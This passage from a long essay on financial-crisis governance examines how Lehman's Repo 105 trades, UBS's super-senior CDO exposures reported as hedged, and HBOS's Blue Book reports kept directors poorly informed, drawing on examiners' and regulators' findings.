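| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's threshold for reopening a closed balance sheet to correct an error was a change of 0.1 in net leverage, typically $1.8 billion, according to the working papers of its auditor, Ernst & Young. Repo 105 changed net leverage by 17 to 19 times the threshold.

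The table also shows that Lehman did reduce its leverage. Between November and May the reported ratio fell by 4.0 points, and without Repo 105 it would have fallen by 3.9. The published figures therefore showed roughly the right trend but understated the level. This mattered because investors compared Lehman with its rivals, and Lehman's staff believed by late 2007 that no other large investment bank still used Repo 105. Valukas did not check whether they were right.

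The timing of Lehman's Repo 105 trades shows that the firm used them to shrink its balance sheet at quarter end. On February 28, 2008, the day before the quarter ended, John Feraca, who ran the desk that arranged Lehman's secured borrowing, told Ian Lowitt that the firm had done $11 billion of the trades through London. He soon raised the figure to $13 billion, and the next day to $17 billion. Lehman's total fell from $49.1 billion to about $23 billion by April 7, then rose above $50 billion at the end of May, when the next quarter ended. Lehman could have borrowed the same money more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same securities and mostly the same lenders. At the February quarter end, one trading head asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions and told him that the cost was irrelevant.

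Lehman had internal limits on Repo 105. Managers had capped it at $22 billion in 2006 and at $25 billion by January 2008, but Lehman exceeded the cap by about $25 billion at each of the next two quarter ends. Another rule limited the quarter-end amount to 120% of the daily average. Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, told Valukas that such rules were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. Valukas thought a useful way of borrowing would not have needed them, and that the only reason to limit the quarter-end increase was to avoid attention.

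### What stopped at the executive committee

None of the seven outside directors whose interviews Valukas cites on the point had known about Repo 105, though they had heard a great deal about leverage. On March 25, 2008, the board's finance and risk committee was told that the whole industry was under pressure to reduce leverage and that Lehman was working on a plan to cut its assets. Three days later, Lehman's executive committee met with "Repo 105/108" on its agenda. Bart McDade, whom Lehman had put in charge of the balance sheet, recommended a cap on its use. When a colleague asked him by email the following week whether he knew about the practice, he replied that it was "another drug we r on".

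The directors' committee met again on May 7 and heard that Lehman's targets should bring net leverage down to 12. The reported figure for the end of May was 12.1, but only because of $50.4 billion of Repo 105. Valukas found no board presentation on leverage from late 2007 or 2008 that mentioned the practice. Executives received a daily balance sheet "scorecard" that often showed the effect of Repo 105, while directors received a ratio that already included the effect, with no indication that it did.

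Martin Kelly, who became financial controller in December 2007, told Valukas that he saw no substance in the Repo 105 transactions. He said he had warned two successive chief financial officers, Erin Callan and Lowitt, that the transactions could damage Lehman's reputation if they became public. Lowitt could recall very little about the subject, even after Valukas showed him his own emails. McDade said he told Fuld in June 2008 that Lehman relied on Repo 105 and should wind it down. The Economist (2010) reported that Fuld denied knowing about the transactions.

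Valukas slightly overstated the directors' agreement when he wrote in his summary that they had told him this was significant information they would have wanted. Christopher Gent said that the volume required disclosure to the audit committee and an investigation, and Roger Berlind said he would have asked the auditors to test the transactions. But Henry Kaufman, who chaired the finance and risk committee, would have wanted to know only if the transactions were huge and broke the law or the accounting rules. He did not consider $50 billion significant, even if it moved net leverage by two points, but would have considered a move of four or five points significant.

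### Matthew Lee's warning

The board had another source of information in the summer of 2008. On May 16, Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division who was responsible for the global balance sheet, wrote to several senior managers about possible breaches of the firm's code of ethics. He wrote that the books showed about $5 billion more in net assets at each month end than anyone was managing, that tens of billions of dollars of balances had no proper support, and that Lehman was not valuing its hard-to-sell assets realistically. He also complained about weak systems, an inexperienced finance office in India and unqualified senior auditors. None of his six complaints concerned Repo 105.

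The letter reached the directors on the audit committee. Lehman's internal audit department investigated it under its head, Beth Rudofker, with help from Ernst & Young. The committee's chairman, Thomas Cruikshank, told Valukas he had made it very clear that he wanted every allegation fully investigated, including any that Lee added later. Other directors remembered the same instruction. On June 5, William Schlich, the partner who led Ernst & Young's audit of Lehman, wrote to two colleagues that the letter was "on its face pretty ugly", but that he was confident it would not lead to significant problems with the accounts.

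On June 12 Schlich and a colleague, Hillary Hansen, interviewed Lee. After they went through the letter, Hansen recalled, Lee "rattled off" further concerns. She wrote in her notes that Lehman had used Repo 105 and Repo 108 to move $50 billion off its balance sheet, and that the assets came back about five days later. Lee's figure was accurate to within 1%. Schlich told Valukas that he did not remember Lee mentioning the subject, but he did not dispute the notes. Hansen had heard the term Repo 105 before but did not know what it meant. She said Schlich explained it to her shortly afterwards.

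The two auditors then took the figure to Gerard Reilly, a Lehman executive who worked on the balance sheet. According to Schlich, who was relying on Hansen's memory, Reilly said he knew nothing about $50 billion of Repo 105. Ernst & Young did not follow up. Reilly's denial is hard to believe, because in March he had explained to Lowitt how a drop in Repo 105 had enlarged one division's balance sheet, and on June 17 he sent Lowitt a document showing a quarter-end total of $50.3 billion. But nobody took notes of the meeting, and Reilly had died by the time Valukas reported, so his account is missing.

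Ernst & Young did not mention Repo 105 when the audit committee met on June 13, the day after Lee's interview, or when it went through the second-quarter accounts with the committee on July 8. It signed its review report on those accounts two days later. On July 22, Rudofker told the committee that the investigation of Lee's allegations had found no material issues. She did not know about the Repo 105 allegation because Ernst & Young had not told her. Its auditors attended her presentation and did not correct it.

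Of all the failures to inform Lehman's board, this one is the hardest to blame on the directors' lack of curiosity. They knew about the whistleblower, Lee, had asked for everything he said, and had given part of the investigation to an outside firm that did not report to Fuld. But the firm did not pass on what Lee told it. There was still time to disclose Repo 105, because Lehman did not file its second-quarter accounts until July 10 and the committee could have insisted on adding a paragraph about it.

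### Ernst & Young's defence

Schlich told Valukas that Ernst & Young had known about Lehman's Repo 105 policy for many years and was comfortable with it. The firm's auditors had checked whether the written policy followed the accounting standard. They had not tested the transactions, and Schlich said an audit did not require them to look at the volume or timing. According to The Economist, Ernst & Young also said publicly that Lehman's reporting followed accounting principles.

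If the rules allow a bank to treat one repo as a sale, they do not obviously forbid it to treat a thousand that way, and an auditor would have trouble justifying stricter rules for some clients. But American courts have held that accounts can comply with each rule and still mislead, which is why Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the standard. Schlich eventually conceded that volume is a factor in questions about a balance sheet. In August and November 2007, Lehman gave his firm a document showing $24.5 billion of Repo 105 in November 2006 and $29.3 billion in February 2007. Schlich did not know whether anyone had asked for later figures.

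The defence also concerns the accounting, but the audit committee had asked what Lee alleged, and Cruikshank wanted to hear it whether or not the accounting turned out to be proper. On June 13 the auditors could perhaps have said that the allegation was a day old and they had not yet checked it, but by July 22 they had had almost six weeks to do so.

### The liquidity pool

Investors worried about Lehman's cash as well as its leverage. Like other investment banks, Lehman relied on short-term loans. It kept a liquidity pool of cash and easily sold securities in case lenders stopped renewing those loans. The Economist described the pool as designed to carry the bank through 12 months of stress, though the pool could do that only if Lehman was free to use it.

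During 2008, much of Lehman's liquidity pool became tied up as collateral. Lehman settled its trades through clearing banks, chiefly JPMorgan and Citigroup, which paid out money for it during the day and recovered it by evening. If Lehman failed during the day, the clearing bank would be left with the loss, so early in the year the two banks began to demand collateral. Lehman reluctantly agreed, but asked them to release the collateral each night, according to a blogger who had read the whole examiner's report and whose account Mother Jones (2010) relayed. The request makes more sense as a way to count the assets in the pool at the end of the day than as a way to raise cash, since Lehman needed the same collateral in place again for the next day's trading. In that case, the pool figure, like the leverage ratio, was right when measured but wrong for most of the time between measurements.

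Lehman continued to report the pool at full size. As late as September 10, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2010), it claimed to have $40 billion, though it had pledged much of this to its clearing banks. In Mother Jones, the blogger put the reported total at $32.5 billion and the usable amount at $2.5 billion at most. The two reported totals probably refer to different days. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that Lehman had much less money available than it reported.

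The directors were no better informed than the market. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, a trade-press article on the examiner's findings, reports that in the months before the bankruptcy Lehman did not tell its board it had pledged billions of dollars of the liquidity pool. A director who saw a figure of $40 billion would have thought the firm could survive a long run of withdrawals. With $2.5 billion, it might not survive a single morning of heavy withdrawals, and the board would have had reason to look much harder for a buyer or new capital while there was still time.

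In the same article Nell Minow, a specialist in corporate governance, argued that the board should share the blame. Her case is better on the liquidity pool than on Repo 105, because directors had to have heard of Repo 105 to ask about it. After Bear Stearns ran short of cash in March, a director needed no inside knowledge to ask how much of the pool Lehman could spend the next day. The director would still have depended on executives for the answer, but they would have had to reveal the pledges or give a false answer.

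In stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, a consultant who helped write the examiner's report argued that many things had weakened Lehman, but that demands for collateral from its clearing banks, mainly JPMorgan, were the immediate cause of its failure. By the last weekend, even the executives were unsure what they could borrow. On Sunday, September 14, the Federal Reserve began accepting more kinds of collateral for emergency loans. Valukas reported that Fuld and Lowitt at first thought this had solved Lehman's problem, but then learned that Lehman's American brokerage could borrow only against collateral it already had at JPMorgan on Friday, and that the money would not be available to open the business in Europe. The directors voted that night to file for bankruptcy, and Lehman filed at 1:45 on Monday morning.

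### Why Repo 105 gave grounds for a lawsuit

Valukas found colorable claims against Fuld and the three chief financial officers who served in 2007 and 2008 (O'Meara, Callan and Lowitt) for their part in misleading accounts or for keeping the board uninformed. He also found a colorable claim against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. He found none over the risk limits, and according to *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, he did not have enough evidence for a claim against the executives over the liquidity pool.

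The main difference between Repo 105 and the limits is that the limits were internal, while Repo 105 affected the quarterly accounts Lehman published for investors. Securities law required the firm to include whatever investors needed to avoid being misled. Lehman stated in its accounts that it treated repos as borrowing, but it did not treat up to $50 billion of them that way. Callan had told analysts that she was trying to give them "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet".

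The business judgment rule protected the executives over the limits but gave them less protection over Repo 105. Repo 105 cost more than ordinary borrowing, and Valukas found few if any documents from the time that gave a reason for using it other than to reduce the balance sheet. He compared it with the AIG case, in which executives had staged a $500 million sham deal to improve the insurer's accounts. Lehman's trades were real, but their purpose was much the same.

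The last difference is that the directors had heard at least a general account of the risk-taking but nothing about Repo 105. Their ignorance of Repo 105 strengthened the case against the executives and, together with the protection in Lehman's charter, ended any case against the outside directors.

Valukas acknowledged that the executives and the auditor had credible arguments in reply, but no trial tested them. Investors settled with Lehman's former directors and officers in 2011 for $90 million, which came from insurance, and with Ernst & Young in 2013 for $99 million. New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young over Repo 105 in 2010 and settled in 2015 for $10 million.

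## UBS: subprime holdings reported as hedged

At UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, senior executives seem to have been almost as badly informed as the board, unlike at Lehman, where executives got a new risk figure every trading day and directors got an average. Between early 2006 and the summer of 2007, a small UBS trading desk in New York built up about $50 billion of super-senior CDO positions. Hardly any of this appeared in the bank's main risk reports, because staff treated the positions as hedged.

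By mid-2008 UBS had written down the value of these and other American debt securities by $42.8 billion, which it recorded as a loss, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an investigation by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS. The Commission wanted to know why the bank had not recognised the size of its subprime holdings until August 2007, and it first made UBS investigate itself. UBS delivered its findings on April 4, 2008, and later that month published a summary, the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*.

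### Where the losses arose

The Shareholder Report covers 2007, when UBS wrote down $18.7 billion on subprime securities, according to the trade-press article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The finance magazine CFO attributed about $12 billion of this to the CDO desk. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* attributes about 10% of the total to the foreign exchange and cash desk, which managed the bank's spare money. The share from Dillon Read Capital Management, UBS's in-house hedge fund business, is less certain because it comes from a blog post, *great ubs mea culpa* (2008), that wrongly describes Dillon Read as an acquisition. The dollar amounts in the last three rows are calculated from the shares.

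| Business | Share of 2007 write-downs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CDO desk | About two-thirds | About $12 billion |
| Dillon Read Capital Management | About 15% | About $2.8 billion |
| Foreign exchange and cash desk | About 10% | About $1.9 billion |
| Other desks | The remainder | About $2 billion |

The CDO desk had 35 to 40 people at its peak. It bought mortgage securities, held them in a "warehouse" until it had enough, turned them into CDOs and sold layers of these to investors. The super-senior layers paid too little interest to attract investors, so the desk kept them. The Commission thought that by the end of the mortgage boom the CDO business worked only because UBS, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and others were willing to keep these layers. UBS's managers saw keeping them as part of a successful business, not as a sign that the market was running short of buyers.

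UBS's foreign exchange and cash desk had put some of the bank's liquidity reserve into a portfolio of $25 billion to $30 billion of highly rated securities, 95% of them tied to American loans. Its traders assumed they could sell these within a month at an acceptable price, and the risk staff agreed. UBS later found that it could not sell them for close to the price it had expected. Lehman could not use much of its own reserve either, but that was because it had pledged the assets as collateral.

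GlobalCapital's *Verdict on Dillon Read* concluded that UBS's investment bank had caused most of the losses, and the figures support this. Dillon Read's share of all write-downs had risen to 22% by June 2008, or about $9.4 billion. Super-senior positions, of which Dillon Read held few, accounted for $21.7 billion, just over half of the total. Early accounts often blamed Dillon Read, and CNNMoney's *How UBS came undone* (2008) gave it a central role in the debacle.

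### How a $100 million position disappeared

UBS hedged its super-senior positions in two ways. In a negative basis trade, it bought insurance on a whole position from a monoline, an insurer that specialises in guaranteeing debts. In what the bank called an AMPS trade, it bought protection on only the first 2% to 4% of losses across a group of positions. The AMPS trades were much cheaper, and according to CFO, UBS tended to choose the cheaper hedge.

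Suppose the CDO desk holds a $100 million super-senior position and buys protection on the first 3%. The protection covers up to $3 million of losses, and UBS bears any loss beyond that.

| Fall in value | Loss before protection | Protection pays | UBS loses | Net exposure in risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing | Zero |
| 5% | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | Zero |
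| 20% | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million | Zero |

The last column is the same in every row because UBS staff counted the position as fully hedged. The reports for senior management showed only net figures, so they left out hedged positions. The Commission found that this included positions with first-loss protection of only 2% to 4%. If UBS had protected all $50 billion of its super-senior positions in this way, a 20% fall in their value would have cost it $8.5 billion. Its actual write-downs on them were more than twice that.

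UBS's net figure for these positions depended on a forecast that they would never lose more than a few per cent. UBS based that forecast largely on their AAA credit ratings, the highest available, and on recent prices. Its value at risk (VaR) and stress tests were based on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. In a model built on such calm years, a loss above 3% would be practically impossible, so a position protected against the first 3% of losses would add nothing to VaR. Staff called such positions "VaR neutral" and left them out of key risk reports.

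A stress test from 2002 was just as mild. According to the Swiss journalist Lukas Hässig in The Sunday Telegraph (2008), UBS estimated that a fall of 20% to 30% in American property prices would cost it $500 million, or 2% of its mortgage holdings of about $25 billion. The 2002 holdings were different securities, but anyone who believed such a result would have thought protection on the first 2% to 4% of losses was ample.

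The AAA rating was misleading because a super-senior layer loses value differently from a government bond. Its holder is safe as long as the layers below can absorb the losses. Most of the loans behind a subprime CDO were American mortgages of similar quality, which could default together and use up the lower layers quickly. The credit rating agencies did not allow for this either.

The desk's ordinary work could also reduce the reported risk while its super-senior holdings grew. Suppose the warehouse contains $160 million of mortgage securities. UBS did not hedge securities in the warehouse, so all $160 million counts as exposure. The desk turns them into a CDO, sells the lower layers for $60 million and keeps the $100 million super-senior layer with its 3% protection. The reported exposure drops from $160 million to zero, although the bank still owns $100 million of the CDO. Managers of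 the fixed-income division, which traded bonds and loans and included the CDO desk, believed that completing such deals made the bank safer.

A position that pays so little interest is worth holding only if it is very large and cheap to fund. UBS had a high credit rating and lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, however risky or hard to sell the assets they bought. As a hypothetical example, if a super-senior position earned 0.2 percentage points more than it cost to fund, $100 million of it would bring in $200,000 a year, and the $17 million loss in the table would take 85 years to earn back. The example shows why the desk needed tens of billions of dollars of super-senior positions to make a noticeable profit.

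A ceiling on the face value of the holdings would have stopped the growth whatever the models showed, but most of UBS's business lines had none. The bank approved AMPS trades one at a time, often after the desk had acquired the position. In mid-2007 staff were preparing to review the trades as a new line of business, which might have led to a ceiling, but they dropped the review when the market collapsed.

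Full insurance was also less safe than it looked. UBS relied mainly on its internal ratings of the monoline insurers and did not allow for how a fall in the value of the CDOs they had guaranteed would also make them less able to pay.

### What each level heard

The CDO desk was four levels below the full board. It was part of the investment bank, which Huw Jenkins ran. Above him were the Group Executive Board, under the chief executive, Peter Wuffli, and then the Chairman's Office, which consisted of the board's chairman, Marcel Ospel, and two full-time vice-chairmen. Ethos (2008), a foundation that represents Swiss pension funds as shareholders, pointed out that UBS's handbook for 2006 and 2007 gave the Chairman's Office "ultimate authority for credit, market and other risk-related matters", and complained that this blurred the line between overseeing risk and managing it.

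The handbook also made Marco Suter, a member of the Chairman's Office, that office's delegate to the executives' risk subcommittee, which dealt with all major risk issues. Unlike Lehman's outside directors, UBS's board therefore had a full-time member assigned to the meetings where executives discussed risk. This should have made the board less dependent on its papers, but the executives on the subcommittee also worked from net figures.

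UBS's risk staff had raised concerns years before the CDO desk began buying. In 2002, according to The Sunday Telegraph, risk managers from Zurich visited the bank's mortgage traders in New York and estimated that it would take six months to a year to sell the traders' positions. They advised against letting the business grow. Hässig wrote that Walter Stuerzinger, the head of market risk, responded by recommending that they look for work elsewhere. A UBS spokesman answered that the securities then losing money dated from 2006 and 2007. That was a fair point, but the risk managers had warned that such large holdings would be hard to sell, which was the problem UBS had in 2007.

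In March 2006 Jenkins presented a growth strategy to the board, which approved it. UBS lagged behind its rivals in fixed income, and consultants had advised the head of its fixed-income division to invest in CDOs. Hässig, citing the Shareholder Report, wrote that the desk's CDO investments grew from nothing in February 2006 to $50 billion by September 2007. If those dates are right, the desk began investing a month before the board approved the strategy. The directors clearly wanted growth in fixed income, but they may have approved a plan to make and sell CDOs without knowing that the bank would keep the largest layer of many of them.

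By the third quarter of 2006, some competitors were reducing their exposure to American housing. UBS's investment bank was heading for record results that year, and group executives were focused on other matters, including Dillon Read. Staff were questioning Dillon Read's performance within six months of its launch in June 2006. In March 2007 the risk subcommittee rejected a request for fixed limits on the balance sheet. It told the group treasurer to keep working on a system that would charge each business more realistically for its funding. UBS introduced that system in the second and third quarters of 2007, after the CDO desk had built up most of its holdings.

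UBS closed Dillon Read in May 2007. John Costas, a former head of the investment bank, had founded it with Wuffli's backing to trade the bank's money and later that of wealthy clients. Wuffli gave him $3.5 billion and 120 staff, according to *UBS Hedge Fund Loss Ensnares Wuffli With Debacle Reprising LTCM* (Harper and Greber, 2007). The business grew to 250 employees, whose bonuses averaged $1 million a year. It lost 380 million Swiss francs on subprime securities before the closure, according to *UBS expects subprime losses of $680 million in third quarter*. Internal auditors later found that Dillon Read had measured and reported its risks late and had not been open enough about how it valued its positions.

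When Dillon Read closed, UBS's investment bank had to take back Dillon Read's positions and staff. This occupied the investment bank's managers and the group's senior executives while they could still have cut the subprime holdings. Internal auditors had explained to the risk subcommittee that a AAA-rated CDO layer did not behave like other AAA-rated debt, and Dillon Read's losses led the subcommittee to request an in-depth study, known as the "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank was running similar risks. The results arrived only after the crisis had begun. If Suter attended as the handbook intended, the Chairman's Office could have known that the risks were being studied, but not yet what the study had found.

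Meanwhile, the fixed-income managers continued to give the group executives optimistic reports. At the end of May they finished a strategy document, the "White Paper", which forecast considerable growth in securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities. This growth would require much higher VaR limits and more of the bank's balance sheet. The White Paper did not go to the investment bank's own management committee. In the second quarter the desk kept still more super-senior positions, and its managers considered asking for higher limits to keep more.

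Wuffli left in July, and Marcel Rohner replaced him. According to UBS's transparency report to shareholders (UBS, 2010), the group's executives recognised how serious the consequences might be only at the end of July, when markets were already under pressure. On August 6 the Chairman's Office and the Group Executive Board received a briefing on the extent of the problem. This is the earliest date by which the top of the board can be shown to have been told the size of the holdings, and the other directors are very unlikely to have learned it sooner.

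UBS warned investors on August 14 that it might have problems. On October 1 it announced that it expected a quarterly loss and had written down its super-senior positions, but it did not say by how much (Peston, 2007). Shareholders thus learned of the losses on these positions almost two months after the chairman had been briefed.

### What staff knew and what nobody had added up

Managers lower down in the bank had some of the missing information. The fixed-income managers knew that the CDO desk was keeping more and more super-senior positions, because they were considering asking for room to keep more. They had also noticed that the American housing market was weakening. The White Paper is the clearest case of filtering at UBS, though it was optimistic and there is no sign that anyone held it back to hide bad news. If the investment bank's management had seen it, the size of the request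 might have led someone to ask how much the desk already held.

UBS also employed analysts who wrote about the decline of subprime mortgages and had questioned since early 2007 whether models could value securities backed by them. They gave investors a telephone presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but their warnings had little effect on the bank's own risk reports. The analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer losses, so the board would have learned from their work that mortgages were in trouble, but not that the super-senior positions were.

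Nobody gave senior management a short summary of all UBS's subprime positions. The CDO desk, Dillon Read and the cash desk each held their own positions, and the data systems held too little about the underlying loans, such as the year they were made. The Commission later calculated that in August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion francs of positions that would lose money if American mortgages fell in value, and 66.1 billion francs that would gain. Netting the two would have been risky, because they were different securities and might not have moved together. But even the net figure, about 108 billion francs, would have startled a board that thought its bank was cautious.

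The main problem at UBS was therefore that its risk reports obscured the danger. They described the positions as hedged, and the people who prepared them apparently believed it. The Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken such risks for larger bonuses. It concluded that the bank's systems produced a great deal of information but no early warning. This makes it harder to explain UBS as a case of executives controlling what their board was told. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because a director who insisted on seeing everything the chief executive saw would still have seen net figures.

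The directors and executives had some information that did not depend on the models. UBS's balance sheet had been growing quickly and steadily, and senior management had discussed limiting it since 2005. Directors could have asked what the bank was buying without understanding AMPS trades. They had also set the investment bank ambitious targets for profit and for catching up with its rivals, while remaining cautious about risk, and could have asked how it was supposed to meet those targets cautiously. The Commission thought the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the stress tests enough. The problem with these tests was not the same as at Lehman, which had left out property. UBS's tests assumed shocks that were far too small, after harsher assumptions had been rejected as unrealistic.

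Better information would probably have changed decisions at UBS. Before the crisis, UBS repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for approval of takeover loans. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, its leaders strongly preferred securities they thought they could sell. Yet they accepted a much larger risk that their reports showed as close to zero. Lehman's directors, by contrast, knew about the move into riskier assets and supported it. If UBS's board had seen $50 billion of super-senior positions in early 2007, it might still have trusted the AAA rating, but it would have had far more reason to object than Lehman's board did.

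### The bank's account and the regulator's

UBS did not at first intend to show its shareholders anything. In January 2008 Ethos sent the bank a list of questions, including how it had set the pay of its risk staff, its chief risk officer and the Chairman's Office delegate to the risk subcommittee. Ethos also asked for a special audit, an outside investigation that Swiss law lets shareholders request. The board objected that the Commission was already investigating, although UBS had refused to share either its answers or the Commission's report with shareholders. On February 27 the audit received 45% of the votes, too few to pass, but Ethos could still have gone to court. According to Ethos, UBS agreed in March to publish a summary of its own report and have an outside expert certify that the summary matched the original. Ethos then dropped its request for the audit.

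The shareholders therefore got the bank's own account instead of an independent one. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the full report, with help from outside law firms and the accountants PwC. A press article, *ubs gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, says the team consisted of 20 UBS lawyers and the report ran to 400 pages. The internal auditors had a stake in the findings because none of their many reviews of the investment bank before the crisis had warned about subprime securities, though they had repeatedly criticised its systems and procedures for approving deals.

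Critics could also point to whom UBS blamed. *UBS Raps Banker for Woes* (Bart, 2008) reported that the bank laid much of the blame on Jenkins, whom it portrayed as ineffectual and distracted. Jenkins had left his post six months earlier. On April 23, two days after the summary came out, shareholders elected Peter Kurer, the bank's former general counsel, to the board so that he could succeed Ospel as chairman. The minutes published by UBS (2008) record a long argument about his suitability, then a 96% vote in his favour. Rohner, who had advised on the 2002 stress test, was chief executive, and Suter had become chief financial officer. Hässig complained in The Sunday Telegraph that the people in charge had all been part of the failed strategy.

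The criticism is strongest on who was responsible, because UBS's report was not meant to establish the responsibility of individual managers and did not rank the causes of the losses. It is weaker on the causes, about which UBS admitted a great deal. AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008) reported the bank's admission that its market risk staff had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its holdings grew, and that its pay system had encouraged risky deals. Some of the bank's leaders also lost their posts despite the report. Ospel had already announced that he would not stand again, and four veteran directors were forced out that summer. The bank then abolished the Chairman's Office and divided its duties among board committees, according to its second-quarter report (UBS, 2008).

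The Commission confirmed UBS's conclusions "in all relevant aspects". This support is useful but only partly independent, because the Commission started from UBS's own inquiry and added its own enquiries and discussions with the people responsible. Its full report, dated September 24, 2008, is confidential. The public version is 16 pages long, names no individual and gives few dates, so readers cannot check its findings against the documents as they can with Valukas's report on Lehman. The Commission had also been supervising UBS while the desk built up its holdings. It acknowledged that supervisors had failed to see the danger in time, but did not examine its own part in any detail.

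The two accounts differ more in their judgments than in their facts, because the Commission had to decide whether the failings UBS described broke the law. It found that UBS had neither correctly assessed nor adequately limited the risks of its super-senior and other mortgage positions, and that this violated the Banking Act's requirement of proper business conduct. But it considered the refusal to limit the balance sheet a legitimate business judgment, and thought the board and senior executives had been justified at the time in making decisions that later proved wrong. It took no action against any current director or executive. Its sharpest remark about individuals was that the large severance payments to some managers who had left the investment bank were "irritating", even though their contracts entitled them to the money.

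The Commission was lenient because it found that nobody at the top knew. This finding is hard to test from outside because it rests heavily on UBS's files and on what the people concerned told investigators. Hässig quoted an unnamed former finance manager who claimed that people inside UBS had regarded a collapse of the American property market as the bank's most dangerous risk. One anonymous remark, made afterwards, is weak evidence against the findings of two inquiries. The desk also bought more in the second quarter of 2007, which is more consistent with ignorance than with expecting a collapse.

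### The decision not to sue

In 2008 and 2009 the Swiss state had to provide UBS with 6 billion francs of new capital, and the Swiss National Bank took over $39.6 billion of its securities. In May 2010 parliamentary committees called on the bank to explain what had gone wrong and why it was not suing its former leaders. UBS replied that October with its transparency report, which also covered a separate tax scandal involving American clients. By then the bank had a new board and management, with Kaspar Villiger as chairman.

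UBS's new leaders had less reason to protect their predecessors, and they were blunt about organisational failings and weak controls. They wrote that they did not want to excuse the mistakes or absolve the people who had made them. But they relied largely on the existing investigations, which filled more than a dozen reports and thousands of pages, to establish what the board had known.

Villiger gave several reasons for not suing. The chances of success were highly uncertain, and the cases would take years, cost a great deal and keep the bank in the news. The reason he called especially weighty was that suing former directors would significantly weaken UBS's position in lawsuits others had brought against it. This is a reasonable argument for a board that has to protect shareholders' money, but it also means UBS had a financial interest in not proving that its former directors had failed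 in their duties.

To answer such doubts, UBS commissioned studies from two outside experts and gave them access to all the relevant reports. Peter Forstmoser, a retired professor of company law in Zurich, examined whether the decision not to sue was defensible and whether the board had enough information to make it. Tobias Straumann, an economic historian, examined why the subprime crisis had hit UBS so hard. UBS placed no conditions on their conclusions, but it chose the experts and the questions. It did not ask either of them to establish which director had received which report, and when.

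Tschopp (2011), who ran the Swiss shareholder group Actares, thought the transparency report undermined UBS's decision not to sue its former leaders. He read it as showing misconduct within the bank's governing bodies that, according to legal opinions UBS already had by its general meeting, could justify claims for damages. He also objected to the board's argument that the former leaders probably could not pay enough to cover such claims. A lawsuit could have recovered only a tiny part of the more than 50 billion francs of write-downs, but it might have made Ospel, Suter and the others explain under questioning what they had asked about the CDO desk before August 6, 2007.

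## HBOS and RBS: what later inquiries found in the board papers

In Britain, a parliamentary commission questioned the former directors of HBOS. One of them was Charles Dunstone, who chaired the committee that oversaw risk in the bank's retail division from 2005 to 2008. A barrister asked whether he had felt qualified to judge the bank's financial controls. Dunstone answered that he could take a view based on his experience of business and common sense. He agreed with the barrister that a more informed view, for instance of the risk controls, would have had to come from someone else on the board.

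The exchange appears in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA. It is the latest of three official reports on the British banks. The FSA published *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* in 2011, and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published *An accident waiting to happen*, on HBOS, in 2013.

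The regulators had the banks' records and interviewed most of the people involved. But they were also writing about their own supervision, and the law required them to let the people they criticised comment on drafts. Parliament wanted a check on the FSA's work. The UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011) names Bill Knight and David Walker as the specialist advisers who gave the Treasury Committee evidence on that work.

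### The Blue Books

HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland. Its Corporate Division lent heavily to property companies, its International Division did much the same in Ireland and Australia, and the bank borrowed much of the money from other banks and investors. Its troubles did not centre on a unit like UBS's CDO desk. Dennis Stevenson chaired the board throughout. James Crosby was chief executive until 2006, and his successor, Andy Hornby, had come to banking from the supermarket chain Asda.

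Each month, directors received a volume of management information called the Blue Book. The investor relations team, whose job was to present HBOS to the stock market, co-ordinated it. The FCA and PRA found that the team saw the Blue Book as an early chance to set out the bank's growth story, which probably explains why growth got so much more space than risk. Good news also got more space than bad. Staff marked important messages in red, but they often marked so much of the text that the colour no longer helped readers find those messages. Divisions reported their figures in different ways, and departures from plan sometimes went unexplained.

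Hornby wrote in the August 2006 Blue Book of the bank's "twin obsessions" with revenue growth and cost reduction. In the year before the crisis began, the chief executive's reports barely mentioned risk, and usually only as a threat to growth. HBOS knew the Blue Books were poor and planned to overhaul them at the end of 2007, but later volumes looked much the same. In mid-2008 its auditor, KPMG, complained that HBOS had not adapted them to the crisis.

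### Growth and property

The directors must have known about the growth, because they approved a plan for it every year. In the plan for 2007 to 2011, HBOS aimed to expand its assets by 10% a year and those of its International Division by 23%. It wanted 15% to 20% of almost every market it considered important. Each division wrote its own plan and head office added them up, which Benny Higgins, who ran the retail division, called "an exercise in arithmetic". If the total fell short of the group's target, head office asked for more growth. The Corporate Division exceeded its lending targets in both 2006 and 2007, and the regulators found no record of a director asking whether it had taken too much risk to do so.

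Peter Cummings, who ran Corporate from 2006, repeatedly told the board that his division followed a low-risk strategy and that its loans were of good quality. Over the same period, the board regularly received a growing list of very large loans to companies rated below investment grade, meaning they had a substantial chance of defaulting. In October 2007 Cummings reported no major backlog of loans waiting to be sold to other lenders. But reports to the board showed that the backlog had reached £5.5 billion in July, up from £3.5 billion a year earlier. Directors who compared these reports with his statement had reason to question it. They would have had more reason if they had seen the division's own figures, which showed that by the end of September it was not actively trying to sell £1.7 billion of these loans.

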